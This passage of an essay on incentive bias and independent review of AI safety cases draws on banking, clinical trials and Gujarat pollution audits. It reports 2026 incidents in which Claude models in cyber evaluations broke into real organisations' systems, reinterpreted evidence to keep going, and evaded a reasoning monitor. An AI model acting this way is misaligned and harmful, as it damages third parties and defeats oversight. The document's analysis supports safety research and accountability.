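Pay tied to company-wide results makes the author care about the company's interests. Headquarters wants that from a factory manager, but the public needs more from someone writing a safety case, because a shareholder who thought only of money would accept ten times as much risk as the world should.

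The best evidence that pay changes assessments of risk comes from banks. Sumit Agarwal and Itzhak Ben-David studied an American bank that switched some loan officers from a salary to pay based on how much they lent. Those officers made more and larger loans, and more of the loans defaulted. In an experiment with Indian loan officers, Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper found that rewarding good loans and penalising bad ones led to more careful screening and more profitable decisions. The effect was weaker when the payment came later. A reward for avoiding catastrophes would come so late that it might have no effect.

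AI companies disclose little about how they pay the people who write their safety cases, but a dispute at OpenAI shows how much equity can matter to staff. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI could cancel equity that departing staff had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign and said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the provision and said it had never used it. Kokotajlo risked his equity to speak out, but few people would do the same over a disputed paragraph in a safety case.

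Giving shares away only partly solves the problem. Anthropic's founders, including the chief executive who approves its Risk Reports, have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. That weakens the motive of personal gain, but someone who wants to give away as much as possible still wants the shares to rise.

Companies could also pay authors for accuracy on claims that they can check soon. Suppose an author states a probability p that the monitor will miss fewer than 2% of harmful answers in its first three months. The company later pays a bonus of up to B:

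```
bonus = B * (1 - (p - outcome)^2)        outcome = 1 if the claim held, 0 if not

expected cost of overstating p by d   =  B * d^2
expected gain from overstating p by d =  S * d      (S = value of a launch to the author)

most profitable overstatement:   d = S / (2B)
```

Accuracy bonuses work only if the author's equity is small. An author with an accuracy bonus and no stake in the launch does best by stating an honest probability. An author with $1 million in shares that would rise 1% on a launch gains $10,000 from it. If each extra percentage point of stated confidence raises the chance of approval by one point, this author does best by overstating the probability by 25 percentage points, even with a $20,000 accuracy bonus. With a tenth as much in shares, the best overstatement would be 2.5 points. A company could pay authors and internal reviewers the value of their equity in cash,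 or in funds that hold no AI companies, although it might lose staff who expect the shares to rise sharply.

Changing pay is worth doing but probably won't remove most of the bias. In the valuation experiments described earlier, even advisers on a fixed fee were heavily biased.

### Tests fixed in advance

Authors who must name their tests before running them have less room to choose favourable ones. Their plan has to cover the model version, the number of runs, the pass mark and the acceptable reasons for discarding a result. Someone else then has to compare the safety case with the plan.

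Medicine has the most experience with such plans. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large American trials of ways to prevent or treat heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure. After 2000, when researchers had to register that measure before starting, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed too, such as the quality of the treatments used for comparison, but a fall from 57% to 8% is hard to explain unless researchers in the earlier trials had some freedom to choose what to report.

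A full list of tests also exposes missing ones. Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials known to the American drug regulator with what appeared in journals. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, researchers left 22 unpublished and presented 11 as positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought 94% of the trials were positive, when the regulator's figure was 51%.

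Plans need enforcement, though. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals, all of which had endorsed guidelines against undisclosed changes to planned measures. In 58 of the trials, the trial teams had left out planned measures or added new ones without saying so, badly enough to need a correction.

AI companies could enforce such plans more easily than hospitals can, because their computers can log every test run automatically. The February report illustrates what a plan would have to specify. On a test of making software run faster, Anthropic had set a threshold of 300 times the original speed, which it equated to 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 reached 427 times with a new set-up but less than half that with the standard one, so the choice of set-up decided whether it crossed the threshold. To its credit, Anthropic reported both results, but it relied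 on a survey to conclude that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough to need the next level of safeguards. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Most of the company's automated tests had become too easy for its models by then, so a switch to other evidence may have been necessary. Even so, the company settled a close question with less objective evidence after a test had given a worrying result.

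A company can also commit to conditions that would make it reopen a safety case. In the same report, Anthropic listed 13 claims on which its argument depended and gave examples of events that would cast doubt on each. Some of these events are easy to check, such as a score above 60% on a test of covert sabotage, or a setting in which fewer than 25 technical staff can see what a model does. Others need interpretation, such as a model that has already passed an alignment audit attempting an "unexpected and egregiously misaligned action" that could substantially raise a listed risk. An author who wants to keep the old conclusion can argue that the action was not egregious.

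Companies are reluctant to bind themselves for long. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic publishes specific safety goals but describes them as "no hard commitments". The company says it tries not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. Mowshowitz expects that if any leading AI company's model technically crosses a threshold but looks harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He points out that Anthropic's August definition of the risk from new biological weapons covers only models that could substitute for scarce human experts, which leaves out other routes to such a weapon.

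Some flexibility is reasonable, because a test that was hard in January may be trivial by June. A company could keep the flexibility and most of the benefit by recording each change, with its reason, before anyone sees the new results. It could also report the old test alongside the new one for one more round.

Even with a good plan, an author can still overstate what a test covered. Three days after publishing its April risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) corrected the text to make clear that staff had tried to defeat only one key component of its monitoring system.

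### Organised opposition

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explained in *Advocates* (1999) why an organisation might hire two biased people instead of one neutral one. Suppose an approver will allow a limited release by default. If only strong evidence of safety turns up, the approver will allow a full release, and if only strong evidence of danger turns up, the approver will order a halt. If both turn up, they cancel out and the limited release goes ahead. The approver can pay people according to the decision, but can't see how hard they looked for evidence.

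Let each search cost 1 unit of effort and succeed 40% of the time. A single analyst earns a bonus w whenever the decision moves away from a limited release:

```
One analyst
  searches one side:     0.4 * w - 1
  searches both sides:   0.48 * w - 2       (0.48 = 2 * 0.4 * 0.6)
  will search both only if 0.08 * w >= 1, so w = 12.5
  expected pay:          0.48 * 12.5 = 6

Two advocates, each paid only if their own side wins
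  each searches if 0.24 * w >= 1, so w = 4.17
  expected pay:          1 each, 2 in total
```

Getting a single analyst to search both sides is expensive, because an analyst who has found evidence of safety loses the bonus by also finding evidence of danger. The analyst therefore has a reason to stop looking or to hide what turns up. If searches succeeded more than half the time, no bonus of this kind would get one analyst to search both sides. Advocates don't have this problem, because none of them gains from the other side's evidence.

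The model supports having a different person make the counter-case, as Barrett's team did from outside the company in its review of Google DeepMind. But it assumes that advocates can hide evidence but not invent it. A challenger who earns a bonus for stopping launches would have an incentive to exaggerate vague dangers, so a company should pay for faults that others can confirm. This would also reduce the problem with relying on a single analyst, who would be paid for each confirmed fault whatever the approver decided.

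An assigned critic may be less useful than someone who really disagrees. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that using a devil's advocate, someone told to argue against a plan, led to better decisions than relying on an expert's advice alone. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that real dissenters prompted more and better ideas than devil's advocates did. In a related experiment, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for their original view.

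Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey tested assigned and sincere dissent on 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Groups whose members all preferred the same option looked mainly for information that supported it. Appointing a devil's advocate reduced this bias somewhat, but including a member who sincerely preferred another option reduced it more. The groups were small and worked on an invented problem, so the size of the difference may not carry over to a team that spends weeks on a safety case. It is still plausible that sincere dissent would help such a team more, because colleagues can dismiss an objection more easily when they know the critic doesn't believe it.

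An AI company could apply this result with little effort. Before choosing a reviewer, it could privately ask qualified staff how convincing they find a draft safety case, then assign the counter-case to one of the most sceptical. The reviewer would also need protection from the launch team, such as reporting to a manager who has no responsibility for the launch.

Anthropic already has parts of such a system. According to its pilot report, the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team saw all the report's redacted passages and could comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. The company published the team's review. Under the current policy, the internal criticism goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer along with the report, and then to the board and the trust. That makes it harder for an approver to suppress an objection, although the board normally sees the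 criticism only after the decision. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties are less reassuring, because the same person helps to approve the report, interprets the policy and receives complaints that the company has broken it.

The August report includes a review by Claude. Mowshowitz notes that Claude shared one of his concerns, that training might have made the alignment tests less informative. An AI reviewer has no shares or career to protect and can read a 186-page report in minutes. But its developer trained it, and it may share blind spots with the model under review. In Anthropic's February tests, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed almost no tendency to grade their own work more leniently, while Sonnet 4.5 showed a modest one. The models in those tests knew the work was their own, which they might not in practice.

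A company can measure how well its internal critics perform. Anthropic's policy sets its own staff the unusually clear goal of finding more ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders who earn rewards for reporting them through its bug bounty programme.

### Post-audits

A post-audit compares a project's results with the forecasts in its proposal. It can correct both deliberate and sincere bias, because an author who expects an audit has a reason to be careful, and the company learns how much to discount the next estimate. Mary Myers, Lawrence Gordon and Michelle Hamer found in 1991 that American firms tended to perform better after adopting thorough post-audits, though firms that are already well run may be more likely to adopt them.

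Fewer than half of the European finance chiefs considered post-audits important for getting truthful forecasts, and it is easy to see why. By the time the results arrive, the manager may have changed jobs, and the factory's earnings may be hard to separate from those of the rest of the business. The money has already been spent, and few people gain by embarrassing a colleague.

Anthropic's policy requires something close to a post-audit. Each Risk Report must cover changes in safeguards since the last one, any missed safety goals, and whether decisions to use powerful models internally between reports still look reasonable. The policy doesn't explicitly require authors to mark which of their earlier predictions were right, though the events of 2026 show how useful that would be.

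### Anthropic's February forecast and the 2026 incidents

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". It argued that if earlier models had been pursuing dangerous goals, their wide use would have produced warning signs, that tests of Opus 4.6 had found no such goals, and that a model making many attempts at sabotage would probably be caught. It also admitted that its automatic monitors missed some internal uses, that nobody had tested those monitors end to end, and that staff might not report every important kind of misbehaviour. In April it said the risk from Mythos Preview was still very low, but higher than for earlier models.

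On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic started searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents, the earliest from April, among 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In these incidents, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

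The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target.

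The search found all three incidents within a day. They had gone unnoticed for up to three months, apparently because nobody had looked.

In August, while collecting transcripts for an investigation by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a group of runs that its first search had overlooked. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office had asked whether the company could confirm that the first three were the only ones. The fourth incident happened in January, before Anthropic published its February report, and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model at the centre of that report.

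Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited the cybersecurity incidents when it raised the misalignment rating to "low" in its August Risk Report. According to Mowshowitz, the individual claims in the report still supported "very low", and Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain.

A simple post-audit of the February report might look like this:

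| What Anthropic expected or described in February | What came to light later | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 has no dangerous goals of its own | In all four incidents, the models pursued only the assigned task and didn't hide their actions | Consistent so far |
| Overeager behaviour is unlikely to contribute to the most serious risks | Overeager models broke into real organisations, though no catastrophe followed | Anthropic says it had underestimated how severe the consequences could be |
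| Misbehaving models would produce warning signs | Anthropic missed the incidents for months, as did the two affected organisations it first managed to reach | Weaker than it seemed |
| Tests before release can detect dangerous tendencies | They gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that of Mythos 5 | Failed for a later model |
| Filters against biological weapons protect the most capable models | They were off for contractors' conversations until April | Wrong when written |

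### Bad luck or bad forecasting?

A good forecast can still turn out wrong, so telling bad luck from a bad forecast requires asking what the author could have known at the time. Anthropic could not have known in February about incidents that began in April. But its own records already included the January incident and the gap in the biological filters, which had existed since the previous May. The Next Web considered that gap the most serious matter in the August report. Anthropic could have found both before it published in February, so bad luck doesn't explain why it missed them.

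The four incidents are weaker evidence of bad forecasting than four independent ones would be, because all of them took place in exercises built by the same outside partner. Suppose that a good forecaster would have put the chance of such an incident at 5% and that the true chance was 30%. One incident is six times as likely at 30% as at 5%. Four independent incidents would be 6^4, or almost 1,300, times as likely, but incidents caused by the same mistake count as little more than one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further case that didn't depend on that mistake. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

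AI companies can also rerun an incident, which a factory's owners can't do. Anthropic restarted the models from points within the incidents to see what else they might have done. In July, it had been somewhat reassured that an internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real. In most of the reruns, the same model continued, so its earlier restraint may have been luck. Mythos 5's bad behaviour was probably not due to chance, because in a simulated version of such an exercise it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The simulations are an imperfect guide, since the newer models took harmful actions only after saying that they thought the environment was simulated.

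The post-audit was also biased. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic changed its mind after a longer investigation, when it found that the models had read the evidence in ways that justified continuing the task. It admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It could have published the facts at once and left the question of blame for later, ideally for someone else to answer.

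Internal reviewers might judge test results more accurately if they saw them before reading the author's argument. One of Anthropic's experiments suggests this, although it tested language models rather than people. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had seen during the incident, but without its earlier reasoning. The copies were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the incident because the reasoning was persuasive.

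Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but finding all four known incidents shows, with 95% confidence, only that the search catches at least 47% of such incidents (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05). It may also do better on incidents its designers already know about. Anthropic could test the search by planting 30 invented incidents in the records. Finding all 30 would show, with 95% confidence, that it catches at least 90% of such incidents.

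## When does independent review improve accuracy?

Review is independent if the reviewers' pay, careers and future work don't depend on the case being accepted. An AI company that searches only its own records may miss problems that an outsider would catch, but hiring an outsider doesn't guarantee a better check, as the failure of the Nimrod's paid adviser showed. The best evidence that independence matters comes from factories in India, where outside auditors reported far more truthfully after the factories stopped choosing and paying them and engineers began to re-check their readings. German bank supervisors missed large errors despite having expertise, access and the power to refuse approval.

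### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. The auditor visited three times a year and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the scheme limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

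These safeguards achieved little. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator didn't trust the reports and seldom used them. According to HKS Case Program (2016), a Harvard teaching case, a group of plant owners sued in 2005 to end the scheme because the regulator had never acted on the reports, but they lost.

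Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe an experiment that they ran with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that they judged subject to this kind of audit. For 233 of them, chosen at random, they changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
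- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

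Late in the second year the engineers also made unannounced visits to some of the other plants, which were still under the old system. The legal limit for dust from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors at these plants reported that 7% of readings were over the limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

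| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors than engineers found a pollutant within its limit (all pollutants) | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, but some auditors evidently still made up readings.

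Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new system. The improvement can't have come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones, so an AI company shouldn't assume that a reviewer with a good reputation will be accurate whatever the terms of the review.

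About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. The size of this effect is less certain than the size of the effect on the reports, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

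Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because accurate reports changed plants' behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over a limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

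### Which change mattered?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. Higher fees alone probably wouldn't have worked, though. Taking all the measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, and the average fee had risen by only 21,000, so an auditor who cared only about money could have kept the increase and continued to invent readings.

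The accuracy bonus probably helped. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new system when the bonus began, with no similar jump elsewhere. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

Re-checking only a fifth of the work can be a strong deterrent to someone who falsifies often:

```
chance of at least one re-check of a falsified visit = 1 - 0.8^n

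n = 1 falsified visit:      20%
n = 5 falsified visits:     67%
n = 10 falsified visits:    89%
```

The best causal evidence on checking by itself comes from Indonesia, where Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 villages that were building roads with public money. He told some of them that government auditors would certainly inspect the project, compared with the usual chance of about 4%. This reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. But the auditors were checking the people who built the roads, not other reviewers.

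More checking doesn't always help. In the same part of Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues also tested extra inspections by the regulator's own staff. Treated plants were inspected more than twice as often, but their average pollution didn't fall significantly. The inspectors had already been targeting the plants they suspected most, so the extra visits mostly went to plants without an extreme violation. A reviewer who samples at random deters falsification, but should also keep some time for whatever looks suspicious.

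Pollution readings are also easier to check than most of a safety case, because an engineer can measure the same chimney again but nobody can measure a model's hidden goals. Even advisers on fixed fees made biased judgements in the experiments described earlier, so the Gujarat reforms would probably improve the accuracy of a claim about a monitor's miss rate more than that of a verdict that a risk is "very low".

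### What happened after the experiment

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors and fixed audit fees across the state in 2015. It had also approved re-checks by academic auditors, but by 2019 officials were still only reading the reports, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). A former official told 3ie that the regulator had adopted the feasible suggestions and left the rest for later.

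India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) later examined audit reports from 2017 to 2019 on 26 industrial units. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of the resulting 2022 audit, notes mismatches between the auditors' air readings and data from the regulator's inspections and continuous monitors. It doesn't give the number of mismatches or show whether the auditors' readings were higher or lower. The units also included refineries and power stations, which are much larger than the plants in the experiment. The mismatches may be unrelated to the missing re-checks, but re-checks would have revealed them sooner.

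The national rules of 2025 let companies hire their own environmental auditors. They forbid other financial ties between a company and its auditor but leave the method of payment to later guidelines (Mongabay, *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities*, 2025). This system is close to the one that failed in Gujarat.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. The international Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, allowed banks to calculate how much capital they needed with their own risk models. For each borrower, the bank estimated the chance of default within a year. A lower estimate reduced the capital required, so the bank had a reason to be optimistic. A company has a similar reason when its safety case determines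 how many safeguards a model needs.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the 45 of 1,603 German banks that adopted model-based capital rules. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years one bank might have a loan to a firm under the new rules while another had a loan to the same firm under the old ones. Both banks estimated the firm's chance of default, but the estimate affected capital only under the new rules. Estimates made under the new rules were 22% to 29% lower than those made under the old rules for the same firm in the same year.

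The banks' estimates were also too low. Among the quarter of new-rule loans that banks rated safest, the average estimated chance of default was 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. Among the quarter rated riskiest, defaults were only 1.2 times the estimate. The error was therefore larger on the safest loans, where a small reduction in the estimate saves much more capital than it does on risky ones. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower estimates than other banks did for the same firm.

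Banks charged higher interest on the new-rule loans, even to the same firm in the same year. This suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than they had reported, although interest rates were available for only a small part of the sample. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the unsecured part of these loans if the requirement had reflected actual defaults.

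### What the supervisors missed

German supervisors seem to have been careful. They approved a model only after the bank showed that it had used the model for at least three years. They also examined each model themselves, withheld approval from those that weren't good enough, and required banks to validate approved models every year.

The approved models were slightly better than the others at ranking borrowers by their likelihood of default, but they underestimated everyone's risk. A supervisor who looked mainly at the ranking could easily miss this. The underestimates were concentrated in loans made after the new rules began, which had no earlier estimates for comparison. The banks did not lower their estimates for existing customers when a model was approved.

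Supervisors also assessed models one at a time, and defaults among safe borrowers are so rare that a single portfolio reveals little:

```
100 loans rated safest, true default rate 0.53%:
  chance of no default in a year = 0.9947^100 = 59%

about 59,500 yearly loan records, all banks together:
  defaults expected from the banks' estimates:   36
  defaults at the actual rate:                  315
```

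A better test is to compare different banks' risk estimates for the same loan, as Plosser and Santos (2018) did in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* for American loans that several banks had made jointly. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan, especially if it was large, risky or hard to assess. An earlier version, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), found that banks' average estimates of the chance of default differed by as much as one percentage point.

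However, disagreement between banks doesn't prove bias. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent*, compared nine large American banks and found that their estimates differed widely, but only a few banks were consistently higher or lower than the rest. The link between low capital and low estimates suggests self-interest.

Later supervisors found errors that earlier approvals had let through. Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank carried out about 200 investigations of models at 65 banks, applying common standards and comparing banks with their peers. Its corrections added about 12% to the risk-weighted value of the loans and other assets covered by those models, the figure on which capital requirements depend. The investigations didn't test whether the corrected models predicted defaults accurately.

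Besides comparing two teams' estimates, reviewers of AI safety cases could look at how the company behaves when its own money is at stake. If a safety case says that a model can work safely without supervision, but the company won't give the model access to its own payment systems, the reviewers should ask why.

### Outside checks on public projects

Norway reviewed 11 public projects between 1997 and 1999 after a series of cost overruns and delays (Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), *Background and history*). In 2000 it began requiring an outside review of the cost estimate before Parliament funds a large project. It later added a review at an earlier stage, before the Cabinet chooses which kind of project to develop. The finance ministry has a framework contract with seven groups of consultants, so a department that wants a new road can't hire whichever firm it likes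 (NTNU, *QA scheme*).

Norway's results with outside review look impressive. James Odeck found that Norwegian road projects from 1992 to 1995 cost an average of 7.9% more than estimated, with individual results ranging from 59% under to 183% over. By comparison, 74% of the reviewed projects cost less than their budgets, and the average project came in 4.8% under, according to Concept (2025), a presentation by the NTNU programme that studies the reviews. Welde and Klakegg (2022), in *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance*, studied 96 projects and attributed the improvement to outside review combined with better estimating methods.

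But the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The budgets of reviewed projects include a contingency meant to give them roughly an 85% chance of being enough. If the earlier estimates had no such allowance, adding 15% to each would have turned the average overrun of 7.9% into an underrun of 6%, without making any estimate more accurate. The reviewed estimates may also still be somewhat optimistic. If the 85% were right, between about 78% and 92% of the 96 projects should have finished within budget, but only 74% did.

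*The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns* (Odeck, Welde and Volden, 2015) found that outside consultants estimated road costs more accurately than the road authority did. The consultants saw the authority's work first, though, which may explain part of their advantage.

The scheme also measures overruns from a budget that Parliament approves late in planning, so costs can rise a great deal before then without counting as an overrun. Norway has since introduced cost targets and a log of changes for this earlier phase. Welde, Aass and Haaskjold discuss these measures in *Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase* ("cost control in the early phase of projects"). An AI company could have the same problem if reviewers see a safety case only after the team has revised the claim several times.

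Independent review has a less encouraging record in American weapons programmes. The Pentagon set up an independent cost-estimating group in 1972, and since the 1980s the law has required an independent estimate before a major programme can enter full development. Yet Mark Arena and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, found in 2006 that completed programmes had cost 46% more on average than estimated at that stage. A RAND study the next year found that the growth of development costs had not improved over three decades.

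In 2009 Congress gave the Pentagon's independent cost estimators a more senior office. By the Pentagon's figures, annual growth in the cost of major contracts fell from about 9% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015. The new office may have helped, but the Pentagon changed many of its other purchasing rules in the same years. David McNicol of the Institute for Defense Analyses has also shown that cost growth depends heavily on how tight defence budgets were when a programme won approval, so any before-and-after comparison is doubtful.

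In 2008, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, compared independent estimates of weapon costs with the armed services' own. The independent estimates were slightly closer to the final cost, but most were still too low. Independent estimators have one less reason to be optimistic, but they still lack facts about a weapon that nobody has built yet.

### The ingredients of accurate review

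Evidence from credit ratings suggests that who pays the reviewer matters. In 2011, Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. Customers' freedom to choose their reviewer seems to matter too. Victor Bennett and colleagues examined about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found that garages passed more cars when they had more local competitors, presumably because a strict garage would lose customers. Both findings are correlations, so they don't establish cause.

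Separating reviewers from the business side within a company may also help. John Griffin and Dragon Tang found that, at one rating agency, the team that monitored complex securities judged them more accurately than the team closer to the business side.

| Ingredient | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the author chooses the reviewer | Gujarat; vehicle tests in New York | Causal only as part of the Gujarat package; otherwise correlation |
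| The reviewer's pay doesn't depend on the verdict | Gujarat; credit ratings | Causal only as part of the Gujarat package; otherwise correlation |
| Someone re-checks the work | Gujarat; village roads in Indonesia | Causal as part of the Gujarat package, and by itself for audits of builders in Indonesia |
| The reviewer has good access | German bank supervisors, who had it and still missed the bias | Weak; no experiment here varied access |
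| The reviewer can stop the project | German supervisors, who could; American cost estimators, who could only advise | Weak; no experiment here varied this power |

Random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and re-checks probably work best together. If plants could still choose their auditors, they would keep hiring those with a reputation for leniency, even at a fixed fee. A randomly assigned auditor could still accept a bribe or skip the visit if nobody re-checked the readings.

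Reviewers need enough access to see the evidence they are assessing. The German supervisors had that access to each bank's model, but they lacked comparisons across banks. A reviewer of AI safety cases might similarly learn more from the test results of several companies than from another month inside one.

A reviewer's power to stop a project could make the safety case more accurate or less. Authors have more reason to fix a problem if the reviewer can block the project, but they also have more reason to hide it. Gujarat's dirtiest plants did respond to the threat of closure. Reviewers with a veto also face more pressure, because a launch may depend on their answer. A company could reduce these problems by giving the veto to someone who reads the review but doesn't depend on the authors for information.

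### The costs of review

The financial cost of independent review is usually its smallest drawback. The Gujarat reforms cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300, based on strong assumptions about pollution's harm. Even a review costing millions would be cheap compared with a disaster of the size considered earlier.

Independent review can cause long delays. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office reported that 24 weapons programmes had spent over two years on average preparing the documents for their latest approval. As many as 56 organisations at eight levels reviewed some of the documents, and programme officials saw little value in about half of the requirements. Reviewers are easier to add than to remove, because nobody wants to be blamed for dropping a check if an accident follows. An AI model may be out of date within months,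 so a two-year review would effectively ban it. Reviewers therefore need to start while the developers are still building the model.

New reviewers also know less about the company they are reviewing. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found in 2004 that American companies were more likely to publish fraudulent accounts during an auditor's first three years. Companies planning a fraud might be more likely to change auditors, so inexperience may not be the whole reason. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields where they need time to learn a client's business. A reviewer of AI safety cases could serve a fixed term of several years that the company can neither end nor renew.

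Finally, authors may take less care if they expect someone else to find their mistakes. Suppose an author leaves 10 faults in a case and a reviewer catches half of them, so that five remain. If the author relaxes and leaves 20, then 10 remain and the review has achieved nothing:

```
faults that remain = faults in the draft * (1 - share the reviewer catches)

careful author, no review:         10
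careful author, reviewed:          10 * 0.5 = 5
relaxed author, reviewed:          20 * 0.5 = 10
```

Reviewers can also become less careful when they know that someone else has already checked the work. In 2023, Dietlind Helene Cymek and colleagues asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half of them saw boards that a robot had already checked. Late in the task, the robot missed five defects. The people working after the robot found 3.3 of these on average, while those working alone found 4.2. The experiment was small, and a tedious search for defects isn't much like reading an argument, but a reviewer who trusts a safety team may well read its case less closely.

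A company could catch careless reviewers with planted errors, as suggested earlier. To keep authors careful, it should record how many real faults the draft had before review, and judge the authors by that number rather than by the corrected version.

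## How independent are the reviewers AI companies use now?

AI companies still choose their own outside reviewers, and none of those reviewers can stop a launch. Some reviewers take no money from the companies, and one group has had much better access since October 2026. European officials can now restrict a model they consider too risky, but American law requires almost no outside review.

### Reviewers inside the companies

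In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to let outside evaluators work inside it with about an employee's level of access. On 29 September Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to partner with independent auditors or evaluators and to hire them by 31 December. Three months is a short time to find qualified people, and a company in a hurry may well pick reviewers it already knows.

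Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's criteria for choosing evaluators. They need expertise in testing the most advanced models, including the ways such tests can go wrong. They should also own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial criterion better than the operational one, since it can't do this kind of work without the companies' cooperation.

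Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work but says pooled or government funding would be better.

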